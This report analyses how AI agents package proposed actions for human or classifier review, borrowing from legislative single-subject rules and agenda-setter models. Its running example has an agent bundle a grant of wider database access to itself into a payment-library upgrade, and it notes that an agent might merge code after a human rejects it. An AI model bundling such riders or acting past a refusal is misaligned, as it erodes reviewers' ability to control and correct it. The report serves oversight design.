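# Bundling and unbundling AI-proposed actions so each one can be reviewed and rejected

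## Proposals, parts and the power to reject

Bundling, in the review of AI agents, means offering several actions for a single yes-or-no decision. Unbundling means dividing them so that a reviewer can accept some and reject others. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and call other companies' online services. Developers let an agent take some of these actions freely and require a person or another system to approve the rest. Often the agent itself determines how many actions each decision covers. Legislatures have long had the same problem with bills, and most American state constitutions prohibit bills that cover more than one subject.

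Almost everything an agent does takes the form of a *tool call*, a request to run one named function with particular values. Editing a code file, emailing a customer, making a payment and changing the agent's own access rights are all tool calls, but they differ in how serious a mistake would be. A developer can undo a file edit in seconds but can't recall a sent email. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists sending email, sending money and deleting data among the actions that need approval. A permission change does nothing by itself, but it determines what the agent can do afterwards, and sometimes how much of that anyone will review.

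In this report, the *proposer* is whoever drafts a change and decides how to package it, usually an agent. The *reviewer* is the person, group or system that can approve or reject the proposal. A *part* is one identifiable action or edit within the proposal, and a *bundle* is several parts submitted together for one yes-or-no decision. The *unit of review* is whatever receives one decision, which may be a tool call, a group of edits, a plan or a whole working session.

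### An invented upgrade

The running example is hypothetical. A shop's website takes card payments using a library, which is a package of ready-made code from an outside supplier. A developer at the shop asks an agent to upgrade the library to the newest version, and the agent returns a proposal with six parts.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| V, version bump | Tells the project to use the new version of the library |
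| C, call edits | Changes the shop's own code to match the new version's functions |
| T, new tests | Checks that payments work under the new version |
| R, retry timeout | Keeps retrying a failed payment for longer before giving up |
| F, reformatting | Changes spacing and line breaks, with no effect on behaviour |
| P, permission | Gives the agent's own account wider access to the shop's database |

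The developer wants V, C and T. She has no strong view about F, is unsure about R, and would refuse P if it were proposed alone. If the six parts are proposed as a bundle, she can accept only all of them or none.

The new version renames functions that the shop's code calls, so approving only V or only C breaks the checkout. This is a *dependency*, meaning that one part works only if the reviewer also approves another. V and C form an *atomic unit*, the smallest set of parts that she can approve without leaving something broken. T depends on that unit, because the tests check the new version's behaviour. R, F and P work with or without the upgrade.

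Six independent choices would give 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 outcomes, but the dependencies reduce that number. Only three outcomes work for V, C and T (none of them, V with C, or all three), while R, F and P can each be accepted or rejected freely, so 3 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 24 outcomes leave the shop with working code. Eight of the 24 keep the upgrade and leave out P, and a reviewer who can only accept or reject the whole bundle can't choose any of those eight.

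An atomic unit is different from a *single-purpose* change. Reformatting forty files serves one purpose, but the developer could accept twenty of the files and reject the rest without harm. V and C have to be accepted or rejected together, yet the new version might bring both a security fix and a new way of handling refunds. Dependencies in the code also don't determine which parts a reviewer wants together. The developer's preferences about P are *separable*, meaning that they don't depend on what happens to the other parts, but her preferences about R may depend on the upgrade. If the new version is slower to respond, she would want the longer timeout only with the upgrade, although the code runs either way.

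P is a *rider*, a part that the reviewer would refuse on its own, attached to something she wants. A rider doesn't require bad intent. An agent that had failed at an earlier task because it lacked database access might add P in the ordinary course of finishing this one. A *logroll* is a bundle that wins a majority by joining parts that each have only minority support. It requires a group of voters, so a developer deciding alone can face a rider but not a logroll.

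### What reviewers decide on today

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the broadest count of current practice, covering 21 production agent systems, 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems had runtime approval, in which the agent pauses and waits for a person to allow or refuse something. Sixteen let people set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may touch, and fourteen let them write rules for it. The counts come from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so they describe what companies disclose and are a better guide to which units of review exist than to how often people use each one. One person classified four fifths of the material, with spot-checks from a second.

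The most common unit of approval is a single tool call. In the versions that Wang and colleagues examined, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running shell commands, the general-purpose agent Manus asked before running terminal commands, and ChatGPT asked before calling outside services. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes what such a request can contain in a business system. The software saves a snapshot of the call, with the tool's name, its input values, the records those values refer to and a risk assessment. If the approver agrees, the agent resumes from that snapshot, so the values cannot change between the approval and the action. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the refusal and the reasons, which it can pass on to the user.

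If the developer in the example reviewed each call separately, she could refuse P by itself. But calls don't always match parts. If the shop's code uses the library in nine files, C may arrive as nine edits, and she could approve V and only eight of the edits, which would leave the checkout broken. A shell command can also chain several actions, so even one call may be a bundle. Small units also risk *piecemealing*, in which a proposer divides one undertaking into steps so small that none gets the review the whole would get.

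A batch presents several calls to the reviewer at once. IsolateGPT, a research system in the survey, groups related operations into one decision to reduce the number of prompts, and Roitman advises developers to present five file writes together instead of one by one. A batch of five edits to the same feature may work well for the reviewer, but a batch could also combine four edits with a permission change.

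Some agents ask the user to approve a plan before they start work. Devin, a commercial coding agent, does this and asks again when the code is ready. Anthropic's *permission modes* page describes a similar process for Claude Code, in which the agent explores the files and then writes a plan. In most sessions, it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can approve the plan and let the agent continue without routine prompts, approve it but review each edit, or ask for more planning. She can also rewrite the plan in a text editor before work begins. A plan is easier to read than the finished code, but it can be vague, and P might appear in it only as "configure database access".

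The largest package in common use is the *pull request*, a set of code changes that someone submits for approval before they are added to the project's main version. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent's pull request that changes source files, tests and deployment configuration. The reviewer examines the diff (a line-by-line comparison of old and new code), the results of automated checks and the project's policies, and can then approve, edit or reject the pull request. The developer could receive all six parts of the payment upgrade in one pull request and edit it to remove P.

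Bindschaedler and colleagues also point out that a human's rejection may not stop the agent. If the agent's process holds the credential for merging the code while the human reads the diff somewhere else, the merge can proceed without her. They propose giving the credential only to a separate component, which checks for a valid approval of that exact version before it acts. They tested the design on records of past work and on synthetic workflows, so its performance in a live pipeline is unknown. Regardless of those tests, dividing a proposal well does not help if the agent can go ahead after a refusal.

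Approval for a whole session is broader than any of these. Several products let a user allow a type of action until the session ends, or permanently, and Wang and colleagues observe that each "always allow" click enlarges the set of actions that run without review. Gemini CLI and Codex, coding agents from Google and OpenAI, raise a separate prompt when the agent needs to go beyond its current limits. This is more useful for a case like P because the permission request appears by itself and is clearly labeled.

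Interfaces also differ in what they show reviewers and how reviewers can respond. The simplest prompts request approval for an action without giving any context. Many show the raw command, which helps few people other than programmers. Diffs and plans show much more, but they accompany file edits and plan approvals, while most prompts in daily use are for individual commands and show little. All the interfaces let reviewers allow or deny an action, and the most common additional option is to remember the choice. Some also accept comments. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets reviewers change an action's values before approving it, which is about as close as current prompts come to letting them reject one part of an action and approve the rest.

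The reviewer can be a second language model. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), this model receives the user's task, the history so far, the raw command and a report of the command's effects, then returns "allow" or "block" with a short reason. It is instructed to assess several questions independently, including whether the command stays within the authorized goal, touches credentials, changes security controls or sets something up to run later. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to choose a safer alternative instead of retrying the same operation in another form.

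Model review has moved quickly into ordinary use. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) describes the existing default, which requests approval for every file write and shell command, and introduces a mode in which a classifier (a separate model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks tool calls instead. The mode became generally available in July, and Anthropic has since made it the built-in default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions. Users can still write rules that force an approval prompt, and an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions eventually triggers one. Even so, this default is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' statement that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge an action's safety.

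When a classifier handles the individual calls, a developer is likely to do most of her own reviewing on plans and pull requests, which bundle many parts together.

### The single-subject rule

A *single-subject rule* limits a bill or ballot initiative (a law that citizens draft and put to a popular vote) to one subject. *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (Marshfield, 2026) traces the usual account of the rule's origins to Rome. Politicians there had learned to pass unpopular laws by joining them to popular ones, and in 98 BC the Romans prohibited laws that combined unrelated provisions. The idea returned in colonial America, where assemblies tried to hide unlawful measures inside lawful acts to get around the Privy Council in London, which could annul colonial laws that conflicted with English law. In a 1702 instruction to Lord Cornbury in New Jersey, Queen Anne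 responded by warning against "intermixing" unrelated matters in a single law.

New Jersey put nearly the same words into its constitution in 1844, the first general single-subject rule in an American state. Thirty-eight states had such a rule by 1900 and 43 by 1960. Ohio extended its rule to citizen initiatives in 1912, and 18 of the 24 states with initiatives now do the same. Some versions allow matters "properly connected" with the main subject, and *germaneness* is how closely a provision must relate to that subject. In Arizona, if an initiative contains a subject that its title leaves out, only that portion is void, not the whole measure. Lawyers call this *severance*, which means removing one part of a measure and leaving the rest in force.

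Marshfield read the 63 state convention debates known to have touched on the rule, starting in 1837, and found a narrower purpose than the general ban on logrolling that courts today often see in it. The delegates mainly targeted private and local laws, such as a divorce for one couple, a charter for one company or a canal for one district. These laws took up most of a legislature's time in those years, and legislators could easily trade votes on them. Indiana's "Mammoth Bill" of 1836 began with two canal projects and grew to eight large works as legislators from excluded districts demanded their own, and it helped to bankrupt the state. At Pennsylvania's convention of 1837, where the rule lost by 55 votes to 60, one delegate complained of a bill that opened a road in Bedford County and also divorced a man from his wife. The delegates' second aim was to make statutes easier to find, since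 states then printed laws in order of passage under titles that ended "and for other purposes".

Marshfield argues for lenient enforcement, and this history helps his case. But he claims only to have found the dominant themes of the debates, and he allows for exceptions such as California. The evidence for that limited claim is good, and includes quotes from delegates who said outright what they wanted to stop.

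The legal material is an analogy, and a legislature differs a good deal from one reviewer facing one agent. Legislators draft bills, trade votes and decide by majority, whereas the developer has no one to trade with and the agent has no vote. The developer also sees the proposal beforehand and can send it back for another draft within minutes, while a court usually reviews a statute after it has passed. She can say what she thinks of P, but judges have to guess what voters thought of each provision in a package. The closest historical parallels are therefore cases in which a single reviewer acted last, such as the Privy Council or the governor of Pennsylvania. The governor received an improvement bill so loaded with local projects that, as a delegate recalled, he had to veto all of it, including appropriations that were proper in themselves.

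Marshfield's finding also bears on which parts deserve suspicion. The delegates worried less about broad laws with many provisions than about particular benefits attached to other business. In the payment upgrade, the developer did not ask for R or F, but both concern the shop's code, whereas P benefits the proposer.

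## How bundling gets unwanted parts approved

A reviewer may approve something she doesn't want because refusing it would also mean refusing something she does want. A simple model shows how much she can lose this way. Let v<sub>i</sub> be the value to her of part i, positive if it makes her better off and negative if it makes her worse off. Refusing everything keeps the status quo, which has a value of 0. When an agent offers several parts as a bundle, she adds up their values and approves if the sum is at least 0.

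Suppose an agent bundles a fix worth +10 to a reviewer with an unwanted change worth −6. The total is +4, so she approves. If she could have decided on each separately, she would have accepted the fix, rejected the other change and ended with +10. Approving the bundle was still better than rejecting it, so thinking about it more carefully wouldn't have helped her.

More generally, let G be the combined value of the parts she wants and H the combined harm of the parts she doesn't. Separate decisions give her G. A bundle gives her G − H if G is at least as large as H, and otherwise she refuses it and gets 0. Bundling therefore leaves her worse off by G or H, whichever is smaller. If the rider were worth −12, she would refuse the bundle and lose the fix, which is worth 10. The model leaves out the time each extra decision takes, and it assumes that her preferences are separable. Parts that form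 an atomic unit, like the version bump and the call edits in the payment upgrade, have a single combined value.

A fix worth 10 can get a rider as bad as −10 approved, and a fix worth 50 can get one as bad as −50 approved. So an urgent security patch can get a much more harmful rider approved than a cosmetic change can.

So far the reviewer has seen every part and therefore can't end up below 0. But if she overlooks a rider worth −15, she approves what looks like a fix worth 10 and ends at −5. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert, 2006) gives an example from the US Senate. In 2004, a large spending bill contained a provision that would have let two committee chairmen see any American's tax returns, and the majority leader said he didn't know who had added it. In 1855, an Indiana court described a similar case, a bill to establish a minor highway that also contained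 a large appropriation for a turnpike. Nobody noticed the appropriation until both houses had passed the bill.

### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

The standard analysis of such offers is Romer and Rosenthal's (1978) *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They modelled a school board or public agency that proposes a level of spending, which voters then accept or reject in a referendum. They call the proposer the agenda setter and assume that it wants the largest budget it can get. If two candidates competed for office by offering budgets, both would move towards the budget preferred by the median voter, with as many voters wanting more spending as wanting less. A setter with no competitor doesn't have to do this, because voters can choose only between its proposal and whatever the law provides if they vote no.

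Suppose a voter's ideal school budget is $5 million, and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the proposed budget leaves the schools with $3 million, she will accept anything up to $7 million. If it leaves them with nothing, she will accept up to $10 million. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that as long as the fallback budget is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the amount the setter can get approved, and may increase it.

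They also give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one, although in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve the project even though they would all prefer a smaller one. Most voters may therefore do better if the setter can raise some tax without asking them. When every dollar needs their approval, a no vote leaves them with no service at all, which makes the setter's threat as strong as it can be.

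The same reasoning applies to the payment upgrade. If the old library has a security hole, the developer may accept the wider database access just to close it. Suppose closing the hole is worth 10 to her and the access is worth −6. If she first applies a stopgap worth 7, such as turning off the vulnerable feature, the upgrade adds only 3. The bundle is then worth −3 compared with keeping the stopgap, so she can refuse it.

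Romer and Rosenthal's setter chooses one quantity, and they deliberately leave out logrolling. The excess spending in their model has the same effect as a rider, but voters couldn't strike it out because it isn't a separate item. An agent's permission request can be excessive in the same way. If the agent needs to read one table but requests access to the whole database, the proposal contains more than the reviewer wants even though it has only one part.

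The setter's power also depends on how hard it is to get another offer. *Chaos, Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (Cooter and Gilbert, 2006) compares legislators with people voting on ballot initiatives. Legislators who defeat a popular bill because of a rider can expect the bill to return in a different form. Voters who defeat an initiative for the same reason may never see it again, because sponsors who cared mainly about the rider have no reason to try again. Voters may therefore have to accept many riders to get the laws they want. A developer who can tell an agent to redo the work without the permission change is in a stronger position than either group, if she notices the change and has time for another draft.

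When a group decides, further rounds don't always weaken the setter. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) considers a setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. The voters are sophisticated, and the setter can't commit to later proposals. She still gets her favorite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point, if preferences meet a condition that holds in many settings with a wide range of possible policies. This result is about legislatures, whereas a lone reviewer who understands each proposal can always keep the status quo by refusing all of them.

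### Three reviewers

The same model can describe a logroll. Suppose three team leads decide by majority vote what goes into a software release. One lead's team wants part A, and another's wants part B.

| | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Reviewer 2 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Reviewer 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +2 |

If the reviewers vote on A and B separately, each part fails by 2 votes to 1, and all three reviewers stay at 0. A and B pass by 2 to 1 as a bundle. Reviewer 3 then loses 2, but the group gains 2 overall, so separate votes here would block a change that does more good than harm.

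Now suppose that Reviewer 3 dislikes the parts more strongly and values each at −3. Nobody's vote changes, so the bundle still passes by 2 to 1. But Reviewer 3 now loses 6 and the total is −2. A vote records which side someone is on and not how much she cares, so the result alone can't show whether the logroll was worthwhile. (Adding the values together also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, which people may reasonably dispute.)

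The arithmetic also explains why logrolling can't happen with a single reviewer. If she would refuse both A and B separately, both have negative values, so their sum is negative and she refuses the bundle. Any bundle she knowingly approves must therefore contain something she wants or at least doesn't mind, and any part with a negative value is a rider.

Whether a bundle passes also depends on whose approval is required. If only Reviewers 1 and 2 must approve, A and B each fail alone, but the bundle passes and leaves both reviewers better off. If Reviewer 3 also has a veto, the bundle fails. A company that requires approval from every affected team protects each team from a logroll at its expense, but it also blocks bundles like the one in the table, where the gains exceed the losses.

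### Exchange and manipulation

Most legal writers had treated riding as a kind of logrolling. Gilbert argues that they are different because a logroll is an exchange. In a logroll, Reviewer 1 accepts a loss of 1 on part B and in return gets a vote for part A, which is worth 3 to her. Gilbert defines a rider as a measure that lacks majority support on its merits but passes because enough of its opponents vote for it without any compensation from its supporters.

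His example is a legislature of ten members, three of whom sit on the committee that decides which bills the others can vote on. Policy A is worth 5 to each of the seven members outside the committee and 3 to each committee member. Policy B is worth 5 to each committee member but −4 to each of the others, so it would lose 7 to 3 on its own. The committee puts A and B in one bill, and the rules don't allow amendments. The bill is worth 1 to each of the seven outsiders, and all ten members vote for it. Its total value is 31, while A alone would have been worth 44.

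Gilbert argues that the seven outsiders did not make a trade when they accepted B to get A, because the committee members benefit from A and would have sent it to a vote anyway, so they gave up nothing. If the committee members had disliked A and released it only in return for votes on B, then B would have been part of a logroll. Whether a bundle is a logroll therefore depends on what the proposer would otherwise have done. An agent told to upgrade a payment library would do so with or without wider database access, so the developer gets nothing for granting it. A contractor who refused to do the upgrade without that access would be proposing a trade, and the developer could decide whether the work was worth granting it.

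A rider doesn't always reduce total value. If B were worth 10 to each committee member, the combined bill would be worth 46, slightly more than A alone. Gilbert objects to the process behind riders and to their effect on majorities. He says that a logroll always leaves a majority of legislators better off and a rider always leaves a majority worse off, but he compares the logroll with the status quo and the rider with the popular measure by itself. Compared with the status quo, all ten legislators gain from the bill with the rider.

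The different baselines are defensible because A could have passed by itself in the committee example, whereas neither part of a logroll could. Likewise, the lone reviewer who approves the fix with the rider ends up 4 better off than before, but she would have been 10 better off with the fix alone.

Gilbert also explains why legislators don't simply remove riders. If they had perfect information, could bargain without effort or delay, and expected to deal with one another indefinitely, they would find each rider, send the bill back and punish whoever had attached it. In practice, they may not know about a rider or who attached it, sending a bill back takes time, and many members leave after a term or two. State legislatures often pass 30 to 40 percent of a session's bills in its last week, and riders can survive that rush even when the rules permit amendments. An approval prompt with only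 "allow" and "deny" buttons is like a bill that nobody can amend. If a developer can edit a pull request, she can remove an unwanted change, but she still has to find it.

### Whether logrolls do harm

Gilbert wants courts to strike down bills that contain riders and to leave logrolls alone. He accepts that some logrolls do harm, but thinks judges can't reliably identify them and so need a general presumption. He offers several reasons to presume that logrolls in legislatures are beneficial.

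Whether a harmful logroll passes depends partly on how easily legislators can bargain. In the harmful version of the three-reviewer example, Reviewer 3 loses 6, while the other two gain 2 each. She could offer Reviewer 2 something worth 5, such as support on a later vote, to abandon the deal. Reviewer 1 couldn't match that even by giving up her whole gain. In the beneficial version, Reviewer 3 loses only 2, so she would gain nothing by offering Reviewer 2 enough to abandon the deal. Harmful logrolls tend to collapse and beneficial ones to survive when bargaining is easy, but both can pass when it is hard.

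Gilbert also expects a ban to mostly affect bargains that legislators were willing to put in one bill, where the public could see them. Legislators can still trade votes across separate bills, which a single-subject rule doesn't cover, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so. Separate bills can also make a legislator's record harder to understand. She might vote against a policy her constituents mildly like in order to win one they strongly want, and a combined bill would show both sides of that trade.

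This case has problems, some of which Gilbert raises himself. Legislators may benefit from a trade that harms their constituents. They might also all lose from logrolling and still be unable to stop. Suppose each gains 5 a year from the deals she joins and loses 6 from the deals that others make. She would be better off if nobody traded, but stopping on her own would take her from −1 to −6. Gilbert doubts that this happens often, because legislators who can cooperate to trade votes should also be able to cooperate to end the practice. This seems hasty, because a few legislators can arrange a trade, but ending all trades requires agreement from many more, including those who benefit from the current deals.

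Gilbert takes the opposite position on ballot initiatives. In *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka*, Cooter and Gilbert (2010) argue that tens of thousands of voters can't negotiate with one another, so nobody can bargain to stop a harmful deal. An initiative's sponsors can combine proposals as they like, but they don't represent the voters. Cooter and Gilbert conclude that the average logroll in an initiative is probably harmful, and they support a rule against combining parts that voters can judge independently.

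They were answering an argument in Hasen and Matsusaka's *Some Skepticism About the "Separable Preferences" Approach to the Single Subject Rule* (2010). Its example has the same structure as the three-reviewer example but larger gains. One voter gets 100 from project A, another gets 100 from project B, and each project gives −1 to each of the other two voters. Both projects fail in separate votes, although each has a net value of 98. Together they pass, because two of the three voters prefer having both to having neither. Requiring separate votes would waste a total gain of 196 and frustrate that majority. Hasen and Matsusaka add that groups with different aims may combine their proposals just to share the cost of getting onto the ballot. They know of no evidence that harmful logrolls are more common than beneficial ones, in initiatives or in legislatures.

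Cooter and Gilbert concede that a particular logroll can do good, but say that the average is what matters. They reason that when people can't bargain, the result is likely to be inefficient, meaning that some other package would have been better overall. This leaves a gap in their argument about the average, because a package can fall short of the best one and still be a large improvement on the status quo. Hasen and Matsusaka's example doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows that beneficial logrolls are possible but not how often they occur.

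In their 2006 draft, Cooter and Gilbert also make an objection that doesn't depend on the average. They oppose logrolling in initiatives mainly because it can lead to cycling, in which every option loses a majority vote to some other option. The table of three reviewers contains a cycle. Reviewers 1 and 2 prefer the bundle to nothing. Reviewers 1 and 3 prefer A alone to the bundle, because both dislike B. Reviewers 2 and 3 prefer nothing to A alone. The outcome therefore depends on which pair comes to a vote last, and it makes little sense to say that any of the three options is what the majority wants. This is a problem for anyone who defends a bundle by pointing to the vote it won. Separate votes give a stable result here, the status quo, but it is worse in total than the bundle.

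Elections also bundle issues. *Issue Unbundling Via Citizens' Initiatives* (2000) explains that citizens have one vote for candidates who take positions on many issues, so policy on a single issue can end up far from what most people want. An initiative lets citizens vote on that issue directly. A sponsor who combines several issues in one initiative reduces this advantage.

Marshfield thinks courts should worry less about bundling. He agrees with Hasen and Matsusaka that nobody knows whether good or bad outcomes are more likely when initiatives combine policies. He adds that voters can reject a package they dislike on balance, so a bundle passes only if a majority judges it an improvement on the status quo. He cites a survey of Californians who voted on five long and conflicting car-insurance initiatives in 1988. Poorly informed voters who relied on a well-known cue, such as an interest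 group's position, voted almost exactly like well-informed ones. This is reasonable evidence that people can compare a complicated package with the status quo, but it doesn't show that they got the parts they wanted. A rider can pass because voters may prefer the whole package to the status quo without wanting every part of it.

Marshfield makes an exception for initiatives that give benefits to particular people or places. Each group only has to vote for its own benefit, and together they will pass all the benefits without negotiating. He therefore favors stricter review of these initiatives, although he says he knows of no quantitative research that tests the idea.

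The disagreement is mostly about how to weigh one voter's gain against another's loss, which doesn't arise when a single developer reviews an agent's work. Apart from the time it takes, deciding on each part separately is at least as good for her as deciding on a bundle. A team that votes on agents' proposals does face the problem. Its members can talk and trade, as legislators do, but an agent that decides what goes into each package has the role of a ballot initiative's sponsor. In that case, the team would do better to negotiate the contents before the vote.

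### Riders without intent

As with the database permission, a rider need not involve bad intent. Romer and Rosenthal note that a school superintendent who asks for too much money may sincerely believe the community needs it. Gilbert's definition of riding refers only to support and compensation, although he calls riding a manipulation of procedure and most of his examples involve self-interested legislators. In the one-reviewer model, the rider leaves the developer worse off by 6 whatever the agent's reasons were.

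The other extras in the payment upgrade could arise just as innocently. A formatting tool might run whenever the agent saves a file, and the agent might extend the retry period after a test payment times out. The developer would still receive changes she hadn't asked for.

A proposer who deliberately adds a rider and knows the reviewer's values will keep it small enough for her to accept. An agent that adds riders accidentally, without considering her values, has no such limit. It may attach a rider worth −2 to one fix worth 10, and a rider worth −12 to another fix worth 10. The developer reviewing them approves the first bundle for a net gain of 8, but rejects the second and loses a fix she wanted. Careless bundling therefore causes reviewers to reject good work as well as approve bad parts, and a team that looks only at what it approved will miss the good work it rejected.

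## Legal tests for whether provisions belong together

Anyone who limits bundling has to decide which parts may stay together. American courts have worked on this for more than 150 years, under state constitutions that limit a measure to one "subject" without defining the word. A Nevada statute on initiatives comes closest to defining it, but Marshfield points out that the statute mostly repeats the test judges were already using.

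### The abstraction problem

In a 1983 article on California initiatives, which Marshfield quotes, the legal scholar Daniel Lowenstein pointed out that any collection of provisions has a single subject if described broadly enough, and even the simplest provision has several if described narrowly enough. A Montana court observed that an initiative to "improve Montana's government" could amend nearly every part of the state constitution and still have one subject. In the payment upgrade, all six parts come under "maintaining the shop's website", but the call edits alone could have nine subjects if each edited file counts as one.

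Which description is right depends on what the grouping is for, not on logic. Gilbert borrows an example from Lowenstein, the list "torts, biology, medicine, surgery". All four belong to university education, but most people wouldn't put them all under legal education, medical education or science. An Indiana court made a similar point when it wrote that subjects result from "classification for convenience".

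This gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the description, usually the proposer. An agent that calls its proposal "payment system maintenance" can include the retry timeout and perhaps the database permission, but it can include much less if it calls the proposal "upgrade the payment library to the newest version."

Limiting a measure to one subject doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand, either. Marshfield repeats the example of an initiative that moves a primary election from June to May and adds a year to the maximum sentence for rape. That initiative is easy to understand even though it has two subjects by almost any description, while a school finance reform may be very hard to follow even though it has only one.

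### Common purpose and germaneness

The most common tests require the provisions to share a purpose or a connection. Indiana courts look for a "reasonable basis" for grouping the parts of a bill, Illinois courts for a "natural and logical connection", and Oregon courts for a "unifying principle". Courts in Pennsylvania, Maryland and Kansas ask whether each provision is germane to one subject. California courts require the provisions of an initiative to be "reasonably germane" to one another.

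Gilbert complains that these phrases give judges and litigants little guidance, and that courts often uphold a bill as "reasonably germane" without explaining what that means. Many courts also resolve doubts in the legislature's favor. Iowa courts strike down a law only if it "clearly, plainly and palpably" breaks the rule. Many states give budget bills even more freedom, since budgets exist to pay for unrelated things.

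A Washington case from 2003, *Citizens for Responsible Wildlife Management v. State*, shows how a lenient test works. An initiative banned certain body-gripping animal traps and the poisoning of animals with two chemicals. Its opponents argued that a voter could reasonably want to ban the poisons and keep the traps. The court upheld the initiative because both bans concerned methods of trapping and killing animals, which gave the initiative "rational unity". Marshfield recommends this approach because it is fairly predictable and leaves the decision to voters. But a voter who wanted only the poison ban had to accept both bans or get neither, so the test did not prevent the problem that riders create.

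The US House of Representatives uses germaneness differently, to restrict amendments rather than the original bill. Its rule, which dates from 1789, requires an amendment to concern the same subject as the bill it would change, but a bill can reach the floor with dozens of subjects. The House has applied the rule quite strictly to amendments. Under its precedents, members can't amend one specific proposal by adding another of the same kind, so they can't add a second territory to a bill that would admit one as a state. The rule takes effect only if someone objects, and a majority can vote to waive it.

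The abstraction problem is smaller when members compare an addition with an existing bill, because they only have to decide whether it fits and don't have to find the subject that best unites a package. The developer's original request could serve the same purpose in the payment upgrade. She asked for a newer version of the library, so the retry timeout, the reformatting and the permission are additions. This works only if the request is specific. If she had asked the agent to "keep payments working", the longer timeout would probably fit the request.

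### Reasonable voters in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts constitution requires the subjects of an initiative to be "related" or "mutually dependent". The state's highest court first looks for a common purpose, but it recognizes that any two laws share one at some level of abstraction. It therefore also asks whether the provisions' similarities outweigh their differences enough for voters to give a single yes or no, and whether the provisions work together closely enough that a reasonable voter could accept or reject them all "as a unified statement of public policy".

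The court has accepted some large packages under this test, including a full scheme to legalize marijuana and license, regulate and tax its sale. It has rejected much smaller ones, including one that combined tougher penalties for animal cruelty with a ban on dog racing and another that combined minimum nurse staffing in hospitals with financial disclosure by the same hospitals. The number of provisions evidently matters less than whether they form one scheme.

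In 2022, the court applied the test to two nearly identical initiatives about drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps, in *Martin El Koussa & others v. Attorney General & others* (FindLaw). The initiatives would have classified the drivers as independent contractors and given them minimum pay, a health care stipend, paid sick time and accident insurance. A vaguely worded section near the end would have barred courts from treating the companies as the drivers' employers, even "indirectly". The judges concluded that this section would make it harder for outsiders, such as a person injured in a crash that a driver caused, to recover money from the company in a lawsuit.

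The judges held that this was a separate policy decision. A voter might strongly support better pay for drivers but strongly oppose giving up her own right to compensation. The initiative's supporters replied that the effect on lawsuits simply followed from classifying drivers as contractors. The court had allowed such effects before, but it distinguished them from an express instruction to other courts. The same distinction helps with the payment upgrade. If the new library waited longer before giving up on a payment, that would be a consequence of upgrading. The agent's own edit to the timeout is an express change, and the developer could have the upgrade without it.

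The obscure wording also counted against the initiatives. The court resolved remaining doubts about their meaning against the drafters, since otherwise it would reward them for hiding controversial provisions. It noted that voters might not know they were making the second decision.

The companies' coalition tried again in the next election cycle. CommonWealth Beacon reported that the coalition, whose backers included Uber, Lyft, Instacart and DoorDash, submitted nine versions of the initiative as a hedge. It later reduced them to five, none of which contained the clause on outsiders' lawsuits. The court approved all five in 2024, in a second case that FindLaw also titles *Martin El Koussa & others v. Attorney General & others*. Three of them took away drivers' rights as employees while giving them a smaller set of benefits. Opponents called the benefits "sweeteners" that would get an unpopular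 change approved. The court answered that a sweetener is allowed if it is related to the rest, and that these benefits were not hidden, since they filled most of the text. It also described relatedness as "a matter of degree", with no clear line.

In 2022, the court stressed that voters might support one part of the package and oppose the other. This was also true in 2024, when a voter could welcome the sick pay and oppose the loss of employee status. The cases differed in how closely the court thought the parts were related and how openly the sponsors had presented them. The weakness of this approach is that a rider can survive if its sponsor connects it to the main subject and describes it plainly. An agent could do this by presenting wider database access as part of managing the new library.

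### The Florida approach

Florida's courts require "oneness of purpose" and have often applied it strictly. In *Save Our Everglades* (1994), the state supreme court considered an initiative to restore the Everglades wetlands and make the sugar industry pay. It found two purposes, one politically popular and the other more doubtful. Many voters might want the wetlands restored but think it unfair to charge a single industry, and they would have to accept or reject both together.

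Four years later, the court applied similar reasoning to a single sentence. The *Health Care Providers* initiative would have guaranteed people's choice of health care provider and prevented any limit on it "by law or contract". The court held that limits in law and limits in private contracts were two subjects, because a voter might want to ban only one of them. In 2000, it rejected an initiative against preferential treatment that named five classifications, including race and sex, and three areas of public life. A separate vote on each combination of classification and area would require fifteen initiatives.

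Marshfield objects that judges can always imagine a voter who would split a measure, so it is unclear how any initiative could pass such a test. He illustrates the cost with Florida's 2024 abortion amendment, which would have protected abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, and afterwards when the patient's health required it. Suppose 10 percent of voters want no restrictions, 41 percent want access with restrictions after viability, and 49 percent want to keep the existing, much stricter law. The 10 percent must accept limits that they dislike, which looks like a forced package. But they still prefer the amendment to the existing law, and with them it has 51 percent. (Florida actually requires 60 percent for an amendment, which Marshfield sets aside here.)

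The example is a good one because the amendment is one point on a scale from strict to permissive, rather than two separate parts, and the 10 percent would like a point further along. Dividing the text into separate questions couldn't give them what they want and keep the support of the 41 percent. With the Everglades initiative, by contrast, someone could have proposed the restoration with another source of money, so voters lost a real choice. A test that requires only a conceivable objection can't distinguish these cases.

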